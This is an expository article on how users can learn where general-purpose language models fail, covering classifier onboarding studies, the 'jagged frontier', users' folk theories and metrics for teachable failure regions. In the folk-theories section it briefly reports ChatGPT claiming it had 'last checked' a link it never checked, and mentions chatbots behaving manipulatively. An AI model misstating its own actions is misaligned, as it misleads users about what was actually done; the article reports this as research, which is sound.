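# Telling users where general-purpose language models fail

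## What a failure region is, and how users of narrow classifiers were taught about them

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to reply to almost any request. They make more mistakes on some kinds of request than on others. An assistant may solve a hard problem and fail on an easy, related one, and both replies will read equally fluently. People who use these systems for work, study or medical questions therefore need some idea of which requests the systems tend to get wrong.

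Research on how to give people that idea began with classifiers, which are simpler systems that sort each input into one of a few categories, such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Hospitals, courts and lenders use classifiers to advise a person who makes the final decision. From 2019 onwards, several research groups tested whether such a person could learn where the classifier goes wrong. Most of their vocabulary also applies to assistants, but much of their method does not.

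### A classifier that fails in one corner

The main example in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) is a classifier that reads a patient's record and predicts whether the patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. A doctor sees the prediction and decides whether to place the patient in a special, costly outpatient programme. Suppose the classifier is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else. Those patients make up a failure region, a describable set of inputs on which a model errs more often than elsewhere. The failure pattern is the plain-language description of that region, here "young patients with low blood pressure", which a colleague could pass on to the doctor.

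Models rarely fail on every input in a real failure region. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) calls a model "error-prone" on a group of inputs if it often fails on them, with the threshold for "often" depending on the stakes. A user who has learned a failure pattern should still expect some right answers inside the region.

The error boundary is the line between the inputs that a system handles well and those that it does not. Bansal and colleagues define it as a function *f* that takes an input and the classifier's output and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is wrong. The decision boundary, by contrast, separates the patients who the classifier predicts will return from those who it predicts will not. The doctor's mental model, meaning the doctor's beliefs about what the system can do and where it fails,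 has the same form as the error boundary, but returns "trust" or "do not trust" for each patient. It is based on what the doctor can see, which may differ from the information the classifier has. For example, the doctor may know that a patient skips the prescribed pills, a fact missing from the electronic record.

Where the doctor's mental model doesn't match the error boundary, the doctor can accept a wrong output, which is overreliance, or override a correct one and lose good advice. A warning that is too broad replaces the first mistake with the second. If the classifier fails on young patients with low blood pressure, a doctor who hears "it is bad with young patients" will stop overrelying on it for those patients but start ignoring its correct predictions about other young patients.

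### What makes an error boundary learnable

A doctor could learn the boundary on the job, by trial and error. Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of learning with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers had to decide whether objects of various shapes, sizes and colours on an assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept a recommendation from an AI system named Marvin or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only when the chance that Marvin was right exceeded 80 percent. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that workers couldn't become good at spotting them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

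Over the rounds, workers learned, and their earnings moved closer to what a player with full knowledge of the boundary would have earned. The process was untidy, as one worker's log shows. Marvin failed on every small circle. After an early loss, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned those as a separate case, made another mistake on a red one, and only then realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before about round 45, which is a long time to spend learning such a simple rule with feedback after every decision.

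Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Adding another feature to a single combination also raised scores, because it made the errors more specific. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew, because each new feature added combinations on which Marvin might fail.

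Randomness hurt workers' performance more. In some versions Marvin was always right outside the failure region but failed inside it only 85 or 70 percent of the time, and workers still improved, but with more difficulty. In another version Marvin failed 85 percent of the time inside the region and 15 percent of the time outside it, and the share of workers who chose the better action stayed close to half throughout. The payoffs may explain part of that result. Outside the region, accepting an 85-percent-accurate Marvin earned about 1 cent a round on average, against 4 cents in the clean version, so a worker who gave up and always pressed "compute" lost little. The result is still relevant, because most real systems make stray errors on both sides of the boundary.

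Learning the boundary improved the joint performance of person and machine. Bansal and colleagues concluded that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance, depending on how learnable their errors are, and that a developer may do well to give up a little accuracy for failures that people can predict. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, an online study of a different game, found that players who won more often also had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities, though good players may simply be better at both.

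The Marvin game leaves out much of what makes the hospital case hard. Workers learned immediately whether they were right, whereas the doctor waits a month to learn whether a patient came back. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, which must have removed some honest people who never found the pattern. The boundary also did not change during the game. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out that developers update their systems, and that these updates can upset users' expectations.

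### Teaching with chosen examples

Onboarding, the training of users before they start work with a system, could shorten the time they spend learning on the job where it fails. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a form of onboarding based on a few well-chosen past cases.

Their design starts from a theory of how doctors learn from examples. Faced with a new patient, the doctor recalls similar ones. If the patient closely resembles a teaching case, the doctor applies the lesson of that case, either "rely on the classifier" or "decide for yourself". If several teaching cases are close, the more similar ones count for more. If none is close, the doctor falls back on habit. The doctor sets a radius around each teaching case that determines which patients count as close, and the teaching tries to influence that radius.

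A program then picks the cases. It needs a collection of past cases with known outcomes, and an estimate of how often the doctor would be wrong on each without help. For each case, it compares the doctor's expected error with the classifier's, and the right lesson is to rely on whichever has the lower error. Starting from an empty teaching set, the program repeatedly adds the case and radius that most reduce the joint error of doctor and classifier. The researchers proved that the strict version of this procedure, in which all cases within a radius must share one lesson, achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of the error reduction of the best possible teaching set.

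The learner goes through four steps with each case:

1. The learner decides the case, just as on the job.
2. The learner sees the right answer, the system's answer, and whether it would have been better to rely on the system.
3. The learner sees two contrasting cases that mark the edge of the region and call for opposite decisions, along with some features typical of the region.
4. The learner writes down a rule that describes the region and what to do there. The doctor might write, "Ignore it for young patients with low blood pressure."

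This worked well on simulated learners who follow the theory perfectly, but people were harder to teach. In an image-sorting task, four teaching cases raised the simulated learners' joint accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 percent.

Mozannar and colleagues used reading comprehension for their human trial. Participants read a passage from Wikipedia and either answered a question about it or pressed a button to let the AI answer. Those who had been taught about the AI could not see its answer first, so they had to rely on what they had learned. The researchers had examined a leading question-answering model and found only a few small error regions. No topic stood out, and one cluster of questions on which the model did worse had no identifiable theme. They therefore built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, including plants, soccer and politics, and always wrong on the others.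 This made the lessons checkable, but it also means that the best-known demonstration of the method needed an artificial system whose failures were much more clearly divided by topic than the real model's.

Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples and then 15 test questions. Without looking at the scores, the researchers judged that 25 of the 50 had drawn the right lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the region was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a rival method, which chose examples using a tool that highlights influential words, only 14 of 50 drew the right lessons.

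Participants with accurate lessons scored 62.8 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. Those with inaccurate lessons scored 53.5. Nobody assigned people to these two groups, and careful readers are more likely both to find the pattern and to answer well, so the nine-point gap overstates the effect of the lessons. The whole taught group scored 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 scored by 50 people who had no teaching. This comparison slightly favors the untaught participants, because they could see the AI's answer before they decided.

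Participants with accurate lessons scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the simulated AI, a less noticed but more discouraging result. The AI never erred on its good topics, so anyone who had the right lessons and followed them should have scored near 100 on those questions, at least for the nine topics that the teaching covered. Participants could see their own rules on the screen while they worked.

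If half of the learners cannot find the pattern, someone else can state it for them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers write short descriptions of how a system performs on subgroups of inputs and show them to users. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the rules, and compared onboarding to the class people take before operating machinery. Neither approach addresses learners who know the rule but do not apply it.

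### Five conditions that an assistant breaks

All this work relied on a fixed task, labelled data, one right answer, a frozen model and repeatable output. The readmission classifier meets all five conditions, but none can be assumed when the same doctor uses a general-purpose assistant.

The classifier has one task, but the doctor may ask the assistant to summarise a patient's history, translate a leaflet and check a dose in a single morning. Stringham and colleagues describe uses ranging from well-defined work in law and medicine to ad-hoc queries. The doctor can infer little about translation from a failure region in dose calculations, and nobody can draw a representative set of teaching cases from requests that users have not thought of yet.

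Labelled data are cases with known answers. Hospital records supply them for readmission because they show whether each patient came back. There is no answer key for a question that a doctor makes up on the spot about one patient's rash. Choosing teaching cases also requires knowing how good the person is. When Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag withheld that knowledge in a simulation, the shortfall from ideal performance roughly doubled, from 6.4 to 13.5 percentage points. That knowledge is also missing for an assistant whose users have every level of skill, on every subject.

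A summary of a patient's history can leave out an allergy even if every sentence in it is accurate. Whether the summary is correct depends on what the doctor wanted it for. The error boundary returns "true" or "false" for each output, and neither value fits this summary.

Warnings learned for a frozen model can go out of date when the model is replaced. Stringham and colleagues give an example with two old OpenAI models. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and marked a skill as worth a warning if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills and GPT-4o had one. A user who had learned all five warnings for GPT-3.5-turbo would have found at least four of them out of date after switching to GPT-4o.

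Lastly, a classifier normally gives the same output for the same record. Assistants usually generate their words partly at random, so a doctor who asks twice whether two drugs interact may get a yes and then a no. To the user, this resembles the version of Marvin that workers barely learned, which failed occasionally on both sides of the boundary.

An organisation can restore some of these conditions by narrowing how the assistant is used, but someone using an open-ended chat doesn't have that help. For example, a hospital can recreate much of the classifier's setting by allowing the assistant only for discharge summaries, keeping one model version for a year and having staff grade a few hundred past summaries.

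### The "jagged frontier"

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper on consulting work by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, introduced the common name for the unevenness of assistants. The paper, which O'Toole (2026) quotes in *Phrase*, a posting to an American Dialect Society mailing list, used "jagged technological frontier" to describe how AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that look about equally difficult. The researcher Andrej Karpathy followed in 2024 with "jagged intelligence". Harvard Business School's account of the paper warns readers against mistaking polished output for sound reasoning.

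The frontier is an error boundary that separates whole tasks rather than patients. "Jagged" means that a user's sense of what is hard is a poor guide to which side of the boundary a task falls on. The boundary has also moved since 2023. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick later noted that very hard mathematics, until recently a famous example of work outside the frontier, had come inside it, while relatively simple visual puzzles and running a vending machine had not.

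## Find out what users already believe about where chatbots fail

People who have used a chatbot for a week already have some idea of what it does badly. They base it on a handful of answers, things they have read, and comparisons with people and machines they know better. Guidance about where chatbots fail has to correct these beliefs or compete with them, so its writers should first find out what users believe and how they came to believe it.

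### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try an assistant on every task, so users generalise from the few they have tried. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule they use the human generalization function. A person starts with a belief, between 0 and 1, that model *f* will answer a question *x* correctly, written *b*(*x* | *f*). After seeing the model's answer to another question, *x′*, the person revises that belief to *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). If the two beliefs are equal, the person learned nothing about *x* from the observed answer.

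The researchers measured this function with an online survey that did not name any model. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's reply to a second question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 judgements.

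In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed no beliefs. To collect enough changes of belief, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the later pairs from those it rated most likely to do so. The full set of judgements therefore contains far more changes of mind than ordinary use would produce.

The revisions that did occur were fairly predictable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 at telling which pairs would lead to a revision, against 0.60 for a method given only whether the observed answer was right. BERT put the average chance of a revision at 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. It predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's beliefs about questions on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television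 sitcom would not change their beliefs about arithmetic. A wrong answer to an easy question about colours made people doubt that the model could handle hard chemistry, while a right answer did little to change their beliefs about it.

Someone who writes guidance can't count on one vivid example to change what users expect on other tasks. A doctor who catches an assistant inventing a journal article may conclude nothing about its dose calculations, so a warning has to name the tasks it applies to. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) seems to point the other way. It reports an experiment in which people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence against it. Perhaps people hold a general opinion of the system, and one more answer is not enough to change it.

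When people do generalise, they reason as they would about another person. Dreyfuss and Raux found in 2024 that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, according to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). That often misleads them. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama-2 70B worked out which position Claire was playing after some footballers swapped places. Respondents became more confident that it could do the same for Alice in a nearly identical problem, but it got Alice's position wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related fault that Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding", in which a model can define a metaphor correctly but still fail to pick out the texts that contain one.

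### How a better model can serve its users worse

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate the harm of wrong generalisation. To put numbers on their example, suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model can do only arithmetic. The user realises this, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers.

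The second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. The user sees it succeed at the harder subject, concludes that it can do all the mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions, of which it answers 200 (67 percent) correctly. Its accuracy in use is a third lower than the first model's, even though it is at least as good on every question.

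Whether the user is worse off with the second model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The second model gave twice as many right answers as the first, but also 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user was better off with the weaker model. One sentence telling the user about the gap in single-variable calculus would have prevented all 100 errors and kept the 200 right answers.

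To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers scored eight of them, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. The score could give wrong answers more weight to represent more cautious users. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50 percent likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca lowest (0.466). For a user who demands 99 percent, Alpaca (0.392) scored higher than GPT-4 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence, and so do worse on the questions people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences.

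The evidence for that reversal is thin. GPT-4 still scored highest for a user who demands 90 percent, and at 99 percent only 0.013 separated the best model from the worst. The expectations were also BERT's estimates for randomly drawn pairs of questions, and nobody observed people choosing what to ask. A simpler result in the same figures may be more solid. People still gave each model roughly a 60 percent chance of success on questions it failed. This follows from the score at the 99 percent setting, which measures almost only how strongly people doubted the answers that turned out wrong and was below 0.4 for every model.

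All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is not a guide to current ones, but the survey method is still useful. A hospital could show its staff an assistant's answer to one of their own tasks, ask how they expect it to do on ten others, and compare their predictions with what it does.

### Gans's model of artificial jagged intelligence

The user in the calculus example generalised too far. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) instead describes a user who reasons perfectly but can't see where the failures are. It is a mathematical model from economics, with no experimental data.

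Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which nearby points have similar values and distant points can differ a lot. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, averaging λ per unit of length. Between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other, which gives the best possible estimate. For a task at distances *a* and *b* from the known points on either side, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap.

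The user may know how good the AI is overall, for example from published test scores, but doesn't see the known points or the expected error on the task at hand. Doing without the AI is worth 0, and using an answer is worth 1 − (error/*q*), where *q* is how much error the user can tolerate. This tolerance is small when the stakes are high and large when answers are easy to check.

Such a user encounters more error than one would expect from the average gap. Gans explains this with a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is larger with randomly scattered points. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap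 of 2/λ. Since the average error within a gap is a sixth of its length, the user's expected error is 1/(3λ), double what one would calculate from the average gap.

So a user who can't tell good tasks from bad should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). Below that threshold, they should not use it at all, even though many tasks would have gone well. A user who could see the expected error on each task would always gain something by using the AI only for the safe tasks. At the threshold, where the uninformed user gains nothing, Gans's formula gives the informed user about a third of the value of an AI that never erred.

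Making the AI bigger and better helps less than one might expect, because errors shrink everywhere but stay just as uneven in proportion. If λ doubles, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80 percent of the distance on the long ones. Users can also try to learn from experience where the AI is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between neighbouring tasks, which fits the slow learners in the Marvin game.

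Two of the assumptions matter for guidance. The first, which the doubling of error requires, is that tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real requests probably cluster around subjects that people also write about a lot, where training data is plentiful, so users' tasks would fall in long gaps less often. The second is that gaps occur at random. If so, there are no failure patterns, because nothing a person could put into words distinguishes the tasks in a gap from the others. Gans mentions a version in which the density of known points varies across tasks and some areas stay hard, and guidance can work only if real assistants resemble that version.

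### Folk theories of failure

Even when users can't see a system's gaps, they form folk theories, which are informal explanations of why it behaves or fails as it does. In focus groups for *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that people built these theories from terms such as "machine learning", their own use of chatbots and analogies with familiar objects, and that the theories then shaped how they used chatbots. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports that when a chatbot behaves manipulatively, users' theories also influence whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves.

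Most folk theories contain some truth. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) traces each of six common ones to a real feature of the systems that people treat as a complete explanation. A theory's predictions matter most to someone writing guidance, because users act on them.

A common belief is that a chatbot is a database with gaps. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university why language models "hallucinate", or produce fluent falsehoods. Some of the 52 who answered described a system that looks up answers and invents one when the entry is missing. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". If even these students think so, the idea is probably common among people with less training. Lin also cites user studies in which people confused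 generating an answer with searching for one.

The database theory implies that a chatbot is safe on well-known subjects and that its errors will disappear once the data are complete. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who showed that models can get facts wrong even when their training data covers those facts well. The theory also doesn't cover tasks with no entry to look up, such as summarising a patient's history. It is more accurate for assistants that search documents before they answer, as many now do.

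Other users react to an error as they would to a person who has been careless or dishonest, or is having a bad day. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied 24 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, in which the user spotted an error and pursued it over several turns. Some users asked the chatbot whether it had hallucinated or deceived them, and others complained to it directly. One wanted the support page for a laptop and got one wrong link after another. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologized and suggested that the link had changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked anything.

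Erdal chose these conversations because the users were holding the chatbot to account, so the sample can't show how common the habit is. People may also talk to a machine this way without believing it is a person. But anyone who takes the comparison with a person seriously will expect the chatbot to know why it made a mistake, to take more care after a reprimand, and to remember a correction next week. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory that this view treats as one: what training fixed in the model, what is in the current conversation, and what the product stores elsewhere. A correction normally affects only the current conversation, unless the product saves it. Users who think the chatbot is having a "bad day" will also expect the same request to go better tomorrow, which is wrong if the request lies in a failure region. Comparing the chatbot to a person also supports the belief that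 caused the problem in the calculus example, that anyone who can do a hard task can do an easy one.

A smaller group of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students blamed the prompt, which they thought was vague or incomplete. This is often correct. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2026) watched 21 students and five professional developers use ChatGPT for a complex web development task, and traced the failures to 12 causes. Users skimmed the replies and left out details, while ChatGPT didn't follow instructions or adjust to how much the user knew. Seventeen of the 26 eventually gave up on it. When the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5.1, it did better on some code it could write in a single step, but the same kinds of failure appeared in multi-step work.

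According to the prompt theory, the right wording will fix any failure. Tie and colleagues cite evidence that elaborate prompting often helps little, and that newer models are less sensitive to it. A user whose task falls in a real failure region can therefore waste an afternoon rewording the prompt. The theory is also very hard to disprove, because there is always another wording to try. A user who blames the prompt for every failure never learns anything about the error boundary.

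The fourth theory is that the company deliberately made the model worse. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used language models to label 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to November 2025. About 3.0 percent mentioned a recent decline in quality. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 27.2 percent of posts complained about the new version, the removal of the older GPT-4o or lost conversations. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases similar posts. One user wrote that GPT-5.1 had been "broken all day", and another suspected that OpenAI had withdrawn a model to make room for new voice and video features.

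Companies do change and restrict their models. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). But the posts are weak evidence that a model had become less accurate. Dai and colleagues found reports of decline in 6.6 percent of posts about companionship and only 1.0 percent of posts about therapy, which suggests that many complaints are about a change in the model's personality. Answers are also partly random, so a few bad ones in an afternoon can look like a decline.

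Users who believe the company has weakened the model will assume that it could do the task last month and will be able to do it again once the company reverses the change, although often it never could. They also expect the model to be worse in general, so they have little reason to notice that the failures are concentrated in one kind of task.

Many of the students had a more accurate understanding. The largest group of explanations concerned how models generate text, and over 40 percent of those mentioned statistical prediction. Shoufan and Esmaeil want teachers to replace the database theory with the prediction theory. It is more accurate, but it doesn't tell a user which tasks will go wrong, because a model produces right and wrong answers by the same process. People who reduce it to "just autocomplete" also underestimate models. Lin warns that they dismiss what a complete system can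 do with search and other tools, and they would hardly have expected models to become capable of very hard mathematics. Explaining how models work is therefore no substitute for listing their failure patterns.

### Failures that users do not notice

Folk theories can only explain the failures that people notice. Nearly a quarter of the students' comments about types of hallucination concerned false or non-existent sources. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that students caught these errors more easily because anyone can look up a reference, while detecting faulty reasoning takes expertise.

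In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count invisible failures, which are those that nothing in the conversation openly acknowledges. They took about 27,000 English conversations from WildChat, dating from May 2023 to July 2025, with models ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini. One language model rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, and several others looked for signs of failure. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. This is an example of the general tendency, described in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), to assume that what sounds right is right. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what he came for and without saying so.

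After the researchers set aside two large batches of unusual transcripts, 64 percent of the most skilled users' conversations contained a failure, compared with 24 percent for the least skilled. The most skilled users also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. But only 22.1 percent of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6 percent for the least skilled.

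Multiplying these figures gives, per 100 conversations, about 14 failures that pass entirely without comment for the most skilled users and about 21 for the least skilled. The gap in plainly visible failures is much larger, with about 38 for the most skilled and three for the least. The remaining failures were partly visible. Beginners therefore have very few noticed errors from which to learn where the model fails. Unnoticed errors do further harm, because a user who mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will, if anything, trust the model more on similar questions.

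Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers measured it. Users scored higher on skill if they questioned and refined the chatbot's answers, and those same reactions make a failure visible in a transcript. The two measures would therefore be correlated even if skilled users were no better at noticing errors. A user who notices a mistake and closes the window without replying also counts as having had an invisible failure. Potts and Sudhof did find that skill still predicted success and visible failure after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but the labels in that analysis came from the same models.

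Even if the true gap is smaller, it affects how an organisation should study its users. Interviews and surveys will reveal users' folk theories and the errors they remember, which will mostly be obvious ones such as invented references. To learn what its users have missed, a hospital would also need someone with the right expertise to check the answers that nobody complained about in a sample of conversations.

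## Find the failure regions and write them as rules

Grading a sample of conversations gives the hospital a set of wrong answers. Staff can't memorise them all, so somebody has to sort them into a few regions and write a sentence about each. A careful reader can do this by hand for a narrow task. For an assistant with many uses, researchers mostly use a program to sort the answers and a language model to write the sentences.

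### What makes a region worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues judge a candidate region by two numbers, which anyone can calculate from a set of graded answers. Let *W* be the questions that the model got wrong, *C* the questions that it got right, and *G* the questions in the region. Then:

coverage(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

Vertical bars denote the number of questions in a set, and *G* ∩ *W* is the set of questions in the region that the model got wrong. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the region. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the region divided by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong.

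A warning is useful only if its region has both reasonably high coverage and a reasonably high error ratio. The whole dataset has 100 percent coverage, and a region such as "complex problem solving" may come close, but a user who avoided such a region would give up most of what the model does well. A region with one wrong answer and no right ones has an infinite error ratio, but learning about it prevents only one mistake.

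Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a region of 90 questions contains 40 of those errors. The region's coverage is 40 of the 200 errors, or 20 percent, and its error ratio is 40 wrong answers to 50 right ones, or 0.8. A user who stops using the model for these questions avoids 40 wrong answers and loses 50 right ones.

A much better model might get only 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong, with eight of those errors in a region of 90 questions. The coverage is 8/20, or 40 percent, twice as high as before. But the error ratio is 8/82, or about 0.1, so a user who avoids the region gives up about ten right answers for each error avoided.

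If a right answer is worth *v* to the user and a wrong one does harm *h*, avoiding the region benefits the user overall only when the error ratio is greater than *v*/*h*. In the first case, a wrong answer has to do at least 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and in the second, about ten times as much.

The better model's region is still a weak spot, since a question in it is 4.4 times as likely to go wrong as the average question, compared with 2.2 times for the first model. But users should usually be advised to check the better model's answers in its region, rather than to avoid using it there, as they should with the first model. If they check every answer, they will find one error in about every 11 answers in the region, compared with one in about 76 outside it. As models improve, more warnings will have to be advice to check answers, which will help only people who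 are able to do so.

Failure regions also become harder to find when a model makes fewer errors. The second model made 20 errors in 1,000 graded answers, so collecting 200 errors would take about 10,000 answers. Chance also matters more with so few errors. If the 20 errors were scattered at random, a region of 90 questions chosen in advance would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing eight or more of them. But a program that compares many thousands of possible regions can easily find such a region by chance, so any region it finds is worth testing on graded answers that were not used in the search.

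The right cutoff depends on the stakes, so Stringham and colleagues advise researchers to choose it with the people affected, or to test the teaching at several cutoffs. In medical diagnosis, for example, one wrong answer in four could be enough to justify a warning.

### Regions in two old datasets

For their own tests, they called a region teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five teachable skills, which covered 37.6 percent of its errors. GPT-4o's only teachable skill covered 11.2 percent, so a student warned about it would still have been unprepared for about eight of every nine GPT-4o errors. Three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models had between four and seven teachable skills each.

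The other dataset, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The researchers had answers to it only from GPT-3.5-turbo. In mathematics, all five subjects passed the cutoff and together contained all of the model's mathematical errors, so a single warning about mathematics would have worked as well as five. In health, two subjects passed and covered 36.7 percent of the errors. Groups in law, philosophy, physics and chemistry also met the criteria, but none in history or biology did.

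The results show that a language model's errors can contain teachable regions. The earlier reading-comprehension work had put this in doubt because its clusters were small and had no common theme. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show where a current model fails.

### How IntegrAI finds and describes a region

Most datasets aren't sorted into useful groups, so IntegrAI, the algorithm Mozannar and colleagues designed for their 2023 onboarding course, finds the groups itself. One of its test tasks was to decide, with advice from an image-recognition model, whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contains a traffic light.

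The algorithm needs a set of photographs with the right answers and the model's answers. It also needs records of what people answer without help and when they choose to rely on the model. For the traffic lights, the researchers collected these records from 25 participants.

The first step is embedding, which turns each photograph into a long list of numbers so that photographs with similar content get similar numbers. IntegrAI uses CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and sentences in the same space. The phrase "highway at night" therefore gets numbers similar to those of photographs of highways at night, and the algorithm later uses this similarity to describe what it has found.

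A region is a neighbourhood in this space. It has a centre *c*, a radius *γ* and a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the embedding. A photograph with embedding *e*, on which the model gave advice *a*, belongs to the region if

‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*

The algorithm takes the difference between the photograph's embedding and the region's centre, multiplies each part of the difference by its weight, and checks whether the resulting distance is smaller than the radius. Parts of the embedding with weights near zero have little effect on the distance. A region can therefore require a close match on some features of a scene, perhaps the darkness and the type of road, while allowing others, such as the weather, to vary. Each region also has one lesson, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it".

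To choose among possible regions, IntegrAI calculates the gain for each. The gain is the loss from people's present habits minus the loss if they followed the lesson, summed over all the photographs in the region. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gain is the number of mistakes that the lesson would prevent. For example, if people now make 30 mistakes in a region and would make 18 if they ignored the model there, the lesson "ignore the model" has a gain of 12. If they already ignore the model there, the gain is zero, however bad the model is.

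IntegrAI therefore looks for places where people rely on the model wrongly, which are not always the places where the model fails. This spares users lessons they don't need, but it also makes the lessons depend on the habits of the people whose behaviour the researchers recorded.

Four limits keep the regions teachable. Each region must contain between a minimum and a maximum share of the data, a set proportion of its examples must call for the same lesson, and its gain must reach a minimum. In one test, the researchers allowed regions of 1 to 20 percent of the data and aimed for 80 percent agreement on the lesson. The size and agreement limits serve roughly the same purpose as coverage and error ratio.

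The search is difficult because a photograph is either inside a region or outside it, so a tiny shift of the centre usually changes nothing and doesn't show which way to move it. IntegrAI therefore replaces yes-or-no membership with a smooth score that is close to 1 inside the region and close to 0 outside. It turns the limits on size and agreement into penalties, then adjusts the centre, radius and weights in small steps. It does this once for each of the two lessons and keeps the better result. Before looking for the next region, it recalculates the gains as if people had already learned the earlier lessons, so that it doesn't find the same mistakes again.

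At this point the region is a list of numbers that means nothing to a driver. The describing loop turns it into a sentence:

1. A language model reads captions of 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them.
2. The algorithm embeds the description and looks for two counterexamples. One is the example outside the region that most resembles the description, and the other is the example inside the region that least resembles it.
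3. It adds both to the two sets of examples and asks for a new description.
4. It repeats the search and the rewriting for a fixed number of rounds.

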